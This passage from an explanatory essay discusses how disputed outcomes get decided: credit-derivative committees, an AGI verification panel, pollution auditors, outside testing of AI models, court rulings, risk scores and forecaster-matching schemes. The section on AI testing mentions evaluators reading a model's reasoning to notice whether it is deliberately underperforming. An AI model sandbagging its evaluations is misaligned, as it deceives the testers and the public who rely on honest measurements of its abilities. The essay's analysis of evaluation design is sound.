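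Everyone accepted that the Portuguese authorities had imposed losses on the bondholders, but the two sides disagreed about whether moving a debt from one bank to another counted as an intervention under the definitions. The argument over Zelensky's suit was similar. The reviewers had some advantages over the token holders who settled that argument. They had no position in the swaps, they heard each side's best case, and they published their analysis, so buyers and sellers could rewrite their contracts if they disliked the result. A notice from the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2016) gives their conclusion as "the better answer", which is a fair description of what a panel can offer when a text supports two readings.

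### What restrains a member with a position

Suppose a bank on the committee has sold $100 million more protection on a borrower than it has bought. If the committee finds a credit event and the auction price is 40%, the bank owes $60 million. The rules still require it to vote on whether the event occurred, unless the borrower is the bank itself or an affiliate.

The first defences against conflicts of interest were the 80% threshold and publicity. When a lawyer raised the issue in GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, an ISDA spokesman pointed to both and acknowledged that the rules had no explicit language on conflicts. Publicity was meant to discourage self-interested votes, but it may also discourage honest dissent. Linklaters heard that members are reluctant to cast a minority vote because other traders have accused dissenters of voting to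 benefit their own positions.

Since January 2016, members have also had to promise that they have written policies for managing conflicts. The people who decide a firm's vote must be sufficiently independent of its traders. A firm can meet this requirement by giving the job to its legal or compliance department. But the rules allow those people to know the firm's position and don't forbid traders from lobbying them. The committees' secretary doesn't check whether firms follow their policies. One regulator reminded Linklaters that the banks that manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, also had conflict policies.

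Many members told Linklaters that they go further and hide the firm's net position from whoever votes. Members also have a reason to be consistent, since a convenient reading of the definitions may hurt them later. Dealers tend to have bought and sold similar amounts, so they may well have smaller stakes in particular outcomes than hedge funds, which critics want more of on the committees.

There is no good evidence that the committees have been captured, but little of the available evidence could have revealed it. Linklaters found broad agreement that the committees usually reach the right result, but nine of the organisations it consulted were committee members, and ISDA had asked it not to review the substance of any decision. The committees publish their votes, but the banks keep their positions secret, so outsiders can't easily compare the two. Reporters could match UMA votes to bets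 because the blockchain records both.

Linklaters called the conflict the greatest risk in the process and proposed adding up to three independent members, such as retired judges, who could block a decision by voting together. Three would be enough to block today's eleven voting members, but not the twelve of 2024, whose votes would have been exactly the required 80% of fifteen. Linklaters also proposed letting a simple majority refer hard questions to an independent panel. ISDA (2024) reported broad support for both ideas after a consultation.

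In October 2025, a new governance committee went further and voted to seek an administrator, on the premise that market participants would generally stop making the decisions, according to its minutes (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2025). Nine of the eleven firms that now vote on credit events had seats at that meeting, so they were backing their own removal. S&P Global also had a seat, and its Market Intelligence division won the administrator's contract in June 2026. ISDA had told the meeting that infrastructure firms, presumably including S&P, would not help write the selection criteria.

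The removal has not happened yet. In ISDA (2026), the association's general counsel listed a "non-market-participant decision-making body" among the agreed changes. But the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026) states that the appointment does not include approval of any structural change. Any such change still needs a 30-day public consultation and a supermajority of the governance committee. S&P was to take over the administration and the website in fall 2026, while the banks and funds continued to make the decisions.

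### Questions with no public answer

Some questions have no public document like the Bank of Portugal's announcement in the Novo Banco case, so a panel's opinion is the only answer anyone will get.

Forecasts about what AI could do are often hard to score because nobody has run the relevant experiment. For example, somebody in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The techniques existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the program, the forecast would have counted as wrong under a literal rule. In 2019 a small group called Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a set of AI researchers who volunteered to judge such questions. They would say whether they were more than 95% confident that the experiment would succeed with the technology of the day and a fixed budget.

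One of the 76 questions in a companion database asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve to Yes if someone credibly reported such a score, if a council of experts judged it 95% likely that a serious laboratory could build such a model, or if the council was equally sure that a result on another test was as impressive. The last two conditions kept the forecast from depending on which projects interested researchers that year.

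Under the 95% bar, a question can resolve to No even when the council thinks the feat is probably achievable. Suppose the council considers ten feats and rates each as 80% likely to be achievable. All ten questions resolve to No, and if the experts are well calibrated, about eight of those verdicts are wrong. A forecaster who understands this will predict when the experts will become nearly certain, which may be years after the feat becomes possible. A platform could avoid this by scoring forecasts against the council's stated probability instead of a Yes or No.

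Nobody would normally discover the council's mistakes, since the point was to avoid running the experiments. The council could still have measured its error rates by picking a few verdicts at random and paying somebody to build each program, which is expensive for a frontier AI model but quite cheap for an Othello program.

The origin of COVID-19 is a harder case, because no experiment can settle it. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates probabilities for disputed events. It concluded that the virus most likely came from a laboratory and offered to bet $100,000 on that conclusion. Peter Miller accepted and argued that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people. The two sides agreed on two judges, the microbiologist Will Van Treuren and the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer, and paid them for their time. After many hours of recorded debate,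 both judges decided for Miller in February 2024.

This was a well-designed way to decide who should get the money. Both sides had approved the judges, and neither could replace them after an unwelcome remark. The judges' pay did not depend on their answer, and they explained their reasoning in detail. Rootclaim lost the bet but did not change its view of the virus, and it criticized both the format and the judges' handling of probabilities.

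The verdict is weaker as evidence about the virus. A side that argues better than its evidence deserves can mislead both judges, so two judges who watch the same debate are not two independent tests. Other authorities have since disagreed, including the CIA, which said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Nobody can score either verdict, but organisers could score the method by holding similar debates on obscure questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. If the correct side won 19 debates out of 20, a verdict on COVID-19 would deserve much more weight than if that side won 12.

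### The panel that was to recognise AGI

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is hard for a lawyer to check. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the companies' attempts to make the definition usable. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement had treated AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. An accountant could probably apply that test, but it might count a very profitable chatbot as AGI and exclude a brilliant system that its owner gave away.

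In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, which OpenAI had a financial reason to make, but not against a late one, because the experts could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The announcement also left out who would choose the panel's members, who would pay them and what definition they would apply. Experts disagree about what AGI means, so whoever picked the panel could have largely determined its verdict.

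The panel seems never to have had a declaration to verify. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and receives a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are almost certainly right, since the payments and exclusive rights no longer depend on the panel's verdict.

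The companies replaced expert judgment with fixed dates and a cap on payments. This made sense for two businesses that mainly wanted predictable income, but it doesn't help a regulator or forecaster who wants to know whether a system has reached some level of ability.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most of the evidence so far concerns what might go wrong when experts have a stake in their verdict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the problems such a stake caused and what happened when it was removed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The fees were often too low to cover proper measurements, and some auditors appear not to have taken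 them.

The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of these for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
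- Independent technical agencies revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught only about 12% of the violators, so their sensitivity was far lower than that of any authority in the earlier examples. Their readings also clustered just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment.

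Across all the pollutants studied, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Plants responded by reducing their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received honest reports.

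Because the plants were selected at random, it is reasonable to attribute these changes to the new system. The separate effects of its parts are unclear, because treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and re-checks together. The bonus started a year later, but comparing the two years would mix its effect with that of auditors learning how the re-checks worked. The researchers could largely rule out that the new system simply used better auditors, because some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one.

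A little algebra shows why the parts probably need each other. Suppose an honest report of a violation costs the auditor the client with probability r, and the client's future business is worth V. Taking a real measurement costs e. A re-check exposes a false report with probability b, and exposure costs the auditor F. Honest work pays only if

**bF > rV + e**

If V is $1,000, r is 50%, e is $300 and b is 10%, honesty pays only when the auditor stands to lose more than $8,000 from exposure. Random assignment removes the client's power to dismiss the auditor, so r falls to zero and the threshold drops to $3,000. But without re-checks b is also zero, so even an auditor with no conflict of interest does best by skipping the work and inventing a number.

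### Who tests AI models

AI developers also ask outsiders to test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. The developer typically decides whom to invite, which version they see, how long they have and what they may reveal. Some testers charge for this work, so they are in a similar position to the Gujarat auditors under the old system.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations. This safeguard reduces V in the formula above, but not to zero, because METR depends on access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite it next time. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it too has relied on developers agreeing to let it test models before release.

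METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is unusually candid about the terms of the evaluation. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which helps a tester notice whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR said it had not made this arrangement for any other company or report. The evaluators therefore got better evidence but had less freedom to publish it, and there is no reason to think they would always be offered better terms.

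If developers can decide which evaluation reports are published, the public can be misled even if every published sentence is true. Suppose 60% of evaluations are favourable and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. Then 75% of the published evaluations will be favourable. A forecasting platform creates the same distortion if it annuls more of the questions that would have resolved one way than the other. I know of no evidence that OpenAI suppressed a finding about GPT-5, but a reader of an approved report can't tell whether it did.

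Recent rules on outside testing let developers choose the tester. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. California's SB 53, signed two months later, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any.

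Competitors could test each other instead, since they have the skill and no wish to flatter. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a later deal to examine each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract-drafting stage. Ehsan sees in this a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. Rivals also have a conflict of interest, because each might exaggerate the other's faults or go easy on them in the hope of similar treatment. Critics of the Determinations Committees have raised the same concern about banks.

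If AI evaluation followed the Gujarat design, developers would pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control would assign the evaluators. A second team would repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Developers could ask for trade secrets or dangerous details to be removed, but a third party would rule on each request, and developers could not veto conclusions. The repeat tests may be the easiest change to start with because they need only continued access for a second team. They would also give the first team a reason to be thorough.

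The comparison has limits. Auditors can measure smokestack emissions with a standard instrument, and Gujarat had enough licensed auditors to assign them at random. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model well, and evaluators may miss a dangerous ability because they didn't find the right way to bring it out. If a second team finds it, the first may have been dishonest, careless or less skilled, so heavily penalising every discrepancy would drive good evaluators away. A bonus for finding what others missed would suit this work better.

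## Courts and other authorities that answer late

Judges work under much the same terms as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did after the reform. The public pays them, many courts assign cases at random, and a higher court can review their decisions. A US federal judge must step aside if they own even a small financial stake in one of the parties, a rule that would disqualify many UMA voters. Each side can challenge the other's evidence, and judges usually give written reasons, although juries don't.

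All this makes courts fairly hard to capture. But they are slow, and they often answer a different question from the one a forecaster or developer has in mind.

### What a verdict establishes

A US criminal court should convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually needs only to find one side's account more likely than not. In 1995 a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths. Both juries may have applied their standard correctly, so anyone writing a question about whether "a court" held him responsible would have to specify which court.

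Suppose that the evidence makes each of 100 defendants 80% likely to have done what they are accused of, and that a criminal jury convicts only above 95%. Criminal juries would acquit all 100, including about 80 who did it. Civil juries would find all 100 liable, including about 20 who didn't do it. No jury would have made a legal mistake, but anyone who labels the acquitted defendants "innocent" would get most of the labels wrong.

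Many cases also end without a trial. More than nine in ten US criminal convictions come from guilty pleas. Some defendants plead guilty to a lesser offence than the one they committed, or to an offence they didn't commit, because they fear a longer sentence. Companies often settle civil suits without admitting anything. If Polymarket settled with the two traders who sued it over Strategy's bitcoin sale, no court would decide whether it had broken its contract.

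US appeals courts decide questions of law afresh but generally overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. They can therefore uphold a finding they would not have made themselves, so an appeal may not settle whether the finding was correct.

### Three appeals courts and one exchange

Kalshi began listing contracts on sports events in January 2025, as the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026) recounts. Two months later New Jersey ordered it to stop, citing the state's ban on betting on college sports. Kalshi sued, arguing that its contracts are swaps, a kind of derivative, and that federal law gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on the exchanges it licenses. The law's definition of a swap includes payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

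Each federal appeals court covers a region called a circuit, and its rulings do not bind the others. On April 6, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, sided with Kalshi, with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that a game's result affects sponsors, advertisers and television networks, so Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps and New Jersey can't apply its gambling laws to them. On August 28 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Kalshi in a Nevada case, *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). The court considered the contracts sports bets, not swaps, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026). In September the Sixth Circuit declined to protect Kalshi from regulators in Ohio and Tennessee, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

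A forecaster who had predicted in 2025 that "the courts" would side with Kalshi could have been right or wrong, depending on the resolution rule:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the first federal appeals court to rule side with Kalshi? | Yes |
| Did the appeals court that covers Nevada side with Kalshi by September 30, 2026? | No |
| Did most of the appeals courts that had ruled by September 30, 2026 side with Kalshi? | No, one of three |
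| Had the US Supreme Court decided the issue by December 5, 2026? | No |

Even the "Yes" in the first row should be read with caution, because the New Jersey and Nevada appeals concerned preliminary injunctions, temporary orders that protect one side while a lawsuit continues. To get one, Kalshi had to show the Third Circuit only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which that court defines as "significantly better than negligible" and not necessarily more likely than not. The law firm Katten explains in *Sports Bets or Swaps* that in the Nevada case, Kalshi failed to show that federal law likely overrides the state's.

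On those tests alone, the two outcomes would be compatible. If Kalshi had a 40% chance of winning in the end, it could pass the first test and fail the second. But the courts' legal reasoning conflicts, because one called the contracts swaps and the other said they were not. A resolution rule should therefore specify whether the question resolves on who won the appeal, what the court said about the law, or who finally won the lawsuit.

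An appeals court ruled on a temporary injunction about 13 months after New Jersey's order. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three petitions asking the Supreme Court to step in as of November 9. The dispute had also spread to Utah, where no federal appeals court had ruled. In late October the CFTC sued the state to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies.

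The law may also change before the Supreme Court rules on it. Kalshi asked all the judges of the Sixth Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that rules the CFTC had since proposed undermined the decision. In December, Kalshi accepted that the appeals courts had split but asked the Supreme Court to wait for the new rule, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026). If the Court waits, it may interpret different rules from those forecasters considered. When a question will stay open for years, its writers should specify whether a change in the rules counts towards the answer or annuls the question.

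### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Some US courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial or on parole. Nobody has a complete record of who goes on to commit crimes, so developers train these scores on arrests, charges or convictions instead. ProPublica's widely cited 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, likewise tested it against new charges in public records.

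Suppose 30% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, and never arrest anyone innocent. The arrest records show reoffending rates of 15% and 7.5%. A model trained on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, and it will look accurate when tested on more arrest records. A single correction for the authority's sensitivity s wouldn't help, because s is 0.5 in one neighbourhood and 0.25 in the other.

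Training on convictions instead of arrests would exclude some wrongful arrests from the data. But it would also miss more real crimes, because prosecutors drop cases and witnesses don't always turn up.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Arrest records can be wrong, and some labels are missing altogether. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. The judge's decisions determine which outcomes a model can learn from, even when the model is meant to improve those decisions.

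For example, suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. Half of them have relatives in the courtroom who will try to make sure they return. If released, 10% of this half would miss their court date, compared with 50% of the other half. The judge can see the relatives, but the files don't mention them.

| | Defendants | Would miss court | Released | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
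| Relatives present | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| No relatives present | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 100 |

A model trained on the 600 released defendants predicts that people with such files miss court 17% of the time, but the true figure for all 1,000 is 30%. If a court trusted the model and released everybody, it would expect about 167 missed dates and get 300. Collecting ten times as many cases would not help, because the same judge would still detain the same kind of people, and the data would still omit them.

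Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by comparing judges, using a method they call contraction. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 similar cases each to a lenient judge, who releases 900 defendants, and a strict one, who releases 700. From the lenient judge's 900, the model selects for detention the 200 it ranks as riskiest. The outcomes for the remaining 700 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 90 of them missed court, compared with 120 of the strict judge's 700, the model's choices would have led to 30 fewer missed court dates than the strict judge's, with the same number of people detained.

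This method makes clever use of disagreement between authorities, but it tests the model only in combination with the lenient judge, who had already removed 100 people whose behaviour remains unknown. It also needs random assignment, and it can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used contraction along with other methods to study bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that a model could reduce crime, by which they mainly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both figures come from simulations that depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A judge may also care about things the label leaves out, such as violence, and would then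 look worse when judged on missed court dates than on the goals they were pursuing.

### How often courts convict the wrong person

The best-known estimate of court error concerns US death sentences. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) followed 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, the legal system had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%.

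That count is too low, because many innocent people had not had time to prove their case and others never would. Lawyers and courts examine a case intensively while the defendant faces execution, so the 2,675 of the 7,482 who had moved from death row to ordinary prison terms were much less likely to be exonerated. Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. For each year after sentencing, they calculated the chance of exoneration among people still facing execution, then combined the yearly chances. They estimated that 4.1% would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution for 21 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%.

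Gross and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent, since even close scrutiny won't uncover every mistake. They are probably right, although an exoneration is itself a legal decision, and some exonerated people may have been guilty. The result also doesn't carry over to ordinary crimes. Capital cases usually involve a murder that police are under great pressure to solve, and they get far more review than burglary cases do.

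The 4.1% estimates the share of guilty verdicts that are false, not 1 − c, the rate at which courts convict innocent defendants. Suppose courts convict 960 guilty people and 40 innocent ones. Then 4% of guilty verdicts are false, but c is 60% if 100 innocent people stood trial and 96% if 1,000 did. The study also can't measure s, because nobody reinvestigates acquittals in the same way.

A developer who trains on convictions gets labels with an unknown error rate, and most errors that come to light do so long after the model goes into use.

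### The cost of waiting

Delay also distorts prices. If a contract pays a dollar with probability p after T years, and traders could earn interest at a yearly rate i elsewhere, they will pay at most

**p / (1 + i)^T**

At 5% interest, a contract with a 90% chance of paying $1 in three years is worth about 78 cents today. Reading that price as a probability understates the chance by 12 percentage points, although an exchange can avoid most of this error by paying interest on traders' positions.

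A less obvious problem is that some answers arrive sooner than others. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants plead guilty within a year, while the other 20 wait two years for a trial and half of them win. A researcher who collects the outcomes after one year will find only convictions, although the eventual conviction rate is 90%. A model trained on these early records would learn to predict conviction for everyone, even though every label matches the court's decision. The researcher could avoid this by selecting cases by their starting date and waiting until nearly all of them have finished, but the data would be older.

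*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) points out that forecasters of long-range catastrophes get accurate feedback too slowly for an ordinary tournament to be much use. Some questions, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted, will never have an observed answer. Two proposals replace the slow or missing authority with other forecasters.

### Predicting another team's forecast

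In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. As in UMA's votes, people who expect the others to be honest do best by looking for the truth themselves.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can produce several equilibria, some worse than others. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they could also all repeat the first figure they find online, or all say zero. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the equilibria in which nobody does the research by assuming that at least one forecaster always makes an honest effort,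 that the others know this, and that everyone who does the research expects it to lead to the same answer.

The researchers tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 survey participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One randomly assigned group competed for prizes for coming closest to the real outcomes. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in an earlier government-funded tournament. A control group got prizes by lottery. The median standardized error, where lower is better, was −0.53 in the group rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 in the group rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 in the control group. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which covered the whole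 range of values each person thought possible, the group rewarded for matching the outcomes did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

This is good evidence that people try harder when they have to match an expert panel than when nothing depends on their answer, but weaker evidence for a fully reciprocal system. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the answer everyone else was trying to match was still tied to those outcomes.

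In the second study, conducted in August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 11 individual policies and two bundles of policies would change the total. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, while the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had already reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

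The policy rankings could still be right even though the totals were too low. Later research supported some of them, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the teams' top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order. Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because few places had imposed one that strict. The teams' agreement with each other adds little evidence either way, since they had access to the same epidemiological models and news reports.

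Agreement between the teams can't reveal a mistake they share. Suppose the true number is T, both teams make an error b, and each team also makes its own error, e₁ or e₂. The teams report T + b + e₁ and T + b + e₂. The difference between the reports is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't contain b, so the prize doesn't depend on b.

The prize can even spread an error to someone who has noticed it. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. If her own best estimate is x and she expects the others to be off by b, her best report is

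**x + bπ/(α + π)**

Suppose a forecaster expects 380,000 deaths and thinks the others will say 280,000. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she will report 300,000. Choosing people with strong records makes forecasters less likely to expect the other team to be wrong, but that team may still be wrong. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the tournament, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15%.

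Private information creates the same temptation, since a forecaster who alone has read an important article may leave it out of their answer. Large teams that share what they find reduce this problem. If each of the 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, that team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. The organizers also need to keep the teams anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on their answers in advance.

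### Paying traders on the last report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) takes its ground truth from a later forecaster in the same market instead of a separate team. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and each report one probability. The market has a small, fixed chance of ending after each report, so nobody knows who will be last. The final report serves as the ground truth for everyone except the last k traders, who receive a flat fee.

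If a trader moves the market's probability from q₀ to q and the final report is r, the trader earns

**r·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)]**

A trader who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 points if the final report is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Traders therefore want to predict where the market will end up. If everyone reports honestly, the final trader will know everything the earlier ones knew and more, so an earlier trader's best guess of the final report is their own belief.

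But traders can also influence the final report, since later traders learn from what they say. Two confident reports that agree earn more than two uncertain ones, which gives a trader a reason to exaggerate. The solution is to make sure that many people with fresh information come in between. In a simple case, each trader has one independent clue that points to the right answer with probability a. Then the gap between a trader's own belief and the final report they expect is at most

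**¼ · [a/(1 − a) − (1 − a)/a] · [2√(a(1 − a))]^k**

This shrinks towards zero as k grows. If clues are right 70% of the time, 45 later traders are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. At 60%, the formula gives 149. These are safe upper limits, so fewer traders may be enough, but it would still be hard to find so many independently informed people for an obscure question.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that when k is large enough, honest reporting is an equilibrium in which anyone who deviates expects to earn less. The proof assumes that traders are rational, begin with the same beliefs, and get clues that are independent given the true answer, all of which are standard assumptions for ordinary prediction markets. It adds the assumption that every trader's clue is somewhat informative. Other equilibria also exist. In one, everybody repeats the same number, which is unattractive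 because nobody improves on the previous report and all the scored traders earn nothing. In another, traders all swap the meanings of Yes and No, though Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible.

The weak point is the assumption that traders have independent clues. Suppose ten traders have all read the same document, which has a 70% chance of being right, and each mistakes the others' reports for separate evidence. Starting from even odds, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, so after ten reports the market stands at 99.98%, although it will be wrong 30% of the time. The traders who pushed it there still get paid, and someone who correctly reported 70% near the end would lose money. In an ordinary market, which pays according to the event itself, the overconfident traders would eventually lose money.

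*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes a broader objection, that such a market is a bubble without a fundamental value. This goes a little too far, because the theorem does show that traders have a reason to be honest if they expect others to be. But it doesn't establish whether real traders will expect that. In one market on whether scientific findings would replicate, traders predicted 75% of the outcomes, and the organizers paid out on the final prices because the replications took so long. The review dismisses this as supporting evidence because the traders had believed they were betting on the replications. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call for empirical tests.

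*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises concerns about how much power the last trader has and about running the market without controlling who can join. Stopping the market at random makes it harder to plan a false final report, but it protects much less against someone who opens hundreds of accounts, because one of them may well be last. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting people submit evidence as well as predictions and resolving the market on that evidence. Outsiders could then at least see whether a hundred confident traders were all relying on one document, but someone would have to verify the evidence.

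When a slow authority will eventually answer, organizers could pay half the prize now for matching the other team and half later for matching the real outcome. The forecaster who expected 380,000 deaths, but thought the other team would say 300,000, would then report 340,000, provided she valued the later payment as much as the earlier one. She probably would if she were waiting for a Supreme Court ruling that might come within a year or two, but she would have no reason to if the forecast were about the year 2100, and would again try only to match the other team.

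## Crowds of human labellers

Many AI datasets are labelled by checking people's answers against each other. A developer hires strangers through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, asks several of them the same small question, and usually takes the most common answer as the label. This is cheaper than recruiting two teams of skilled forecasters.

### How a labelling job runs

A crowdsourced job starts with written instructions. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise a medical text of about 400 words in at least 100 words. The researchers warned that they would inspect some of the summaries, and paid $1 for about four minutes' work.

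In most labelling jobs, workers choose an answer rather than write one. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used Mechanical Turk to check doubtful labels in well-known datasets. Workers saw an item, such as a photograph, next to clear examples of its labelled category and of another category that software had suggested. They said whether the item belonged to the first category, the second, both or neither. Five workers judged each item, and the researchers kept the label if at least three supported it.

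Developers often mix test items whose answers they already know into the work. If workers must get 16 of 20 test items right to stay on the job, about 4% of those who are right 90% of the time will fail by bad luck, and about 5% of those who are right 60% of the time will pass. Twenty items are therefore enough to remove most careless workers, but not to measure anyone's accuracy precisely.

The test items also have to counteract the incentive to rush that comes from paying per label. At 5 cents a label, a worker who spends ten seconds on each earns $18 an hour, while one who clicks after three seconds earns $60 if nothing catches them.

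### Agreement corrected for chance

Without an answer key, developers often report how far workers agree. Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two workers sort the same 100 comments:

| | B says harmful | B says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| A says harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 comments. But each of them calls 10% of the comments harmful, so if both had labelled at random at that rate, they would still have agreed 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the workers achieved. If A is the observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance, then

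**κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)**

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is as well as on how accurate the workers are, so it is a mistake to treat a particular kappa as good enough for any job, as researchers sometimes do. If two workers are each right 90% of the time, independently, their kappa is 0.64 when half the comments are harmful but 0.25 when 5% are.

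A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right. Suppose 20 of the 100 comments are harmful, but 10 of those 20 use slang that neither worker knows. Both workers flag the other 10 and nothing else. Their kappa is 1, even though they missed half the harmful comments.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

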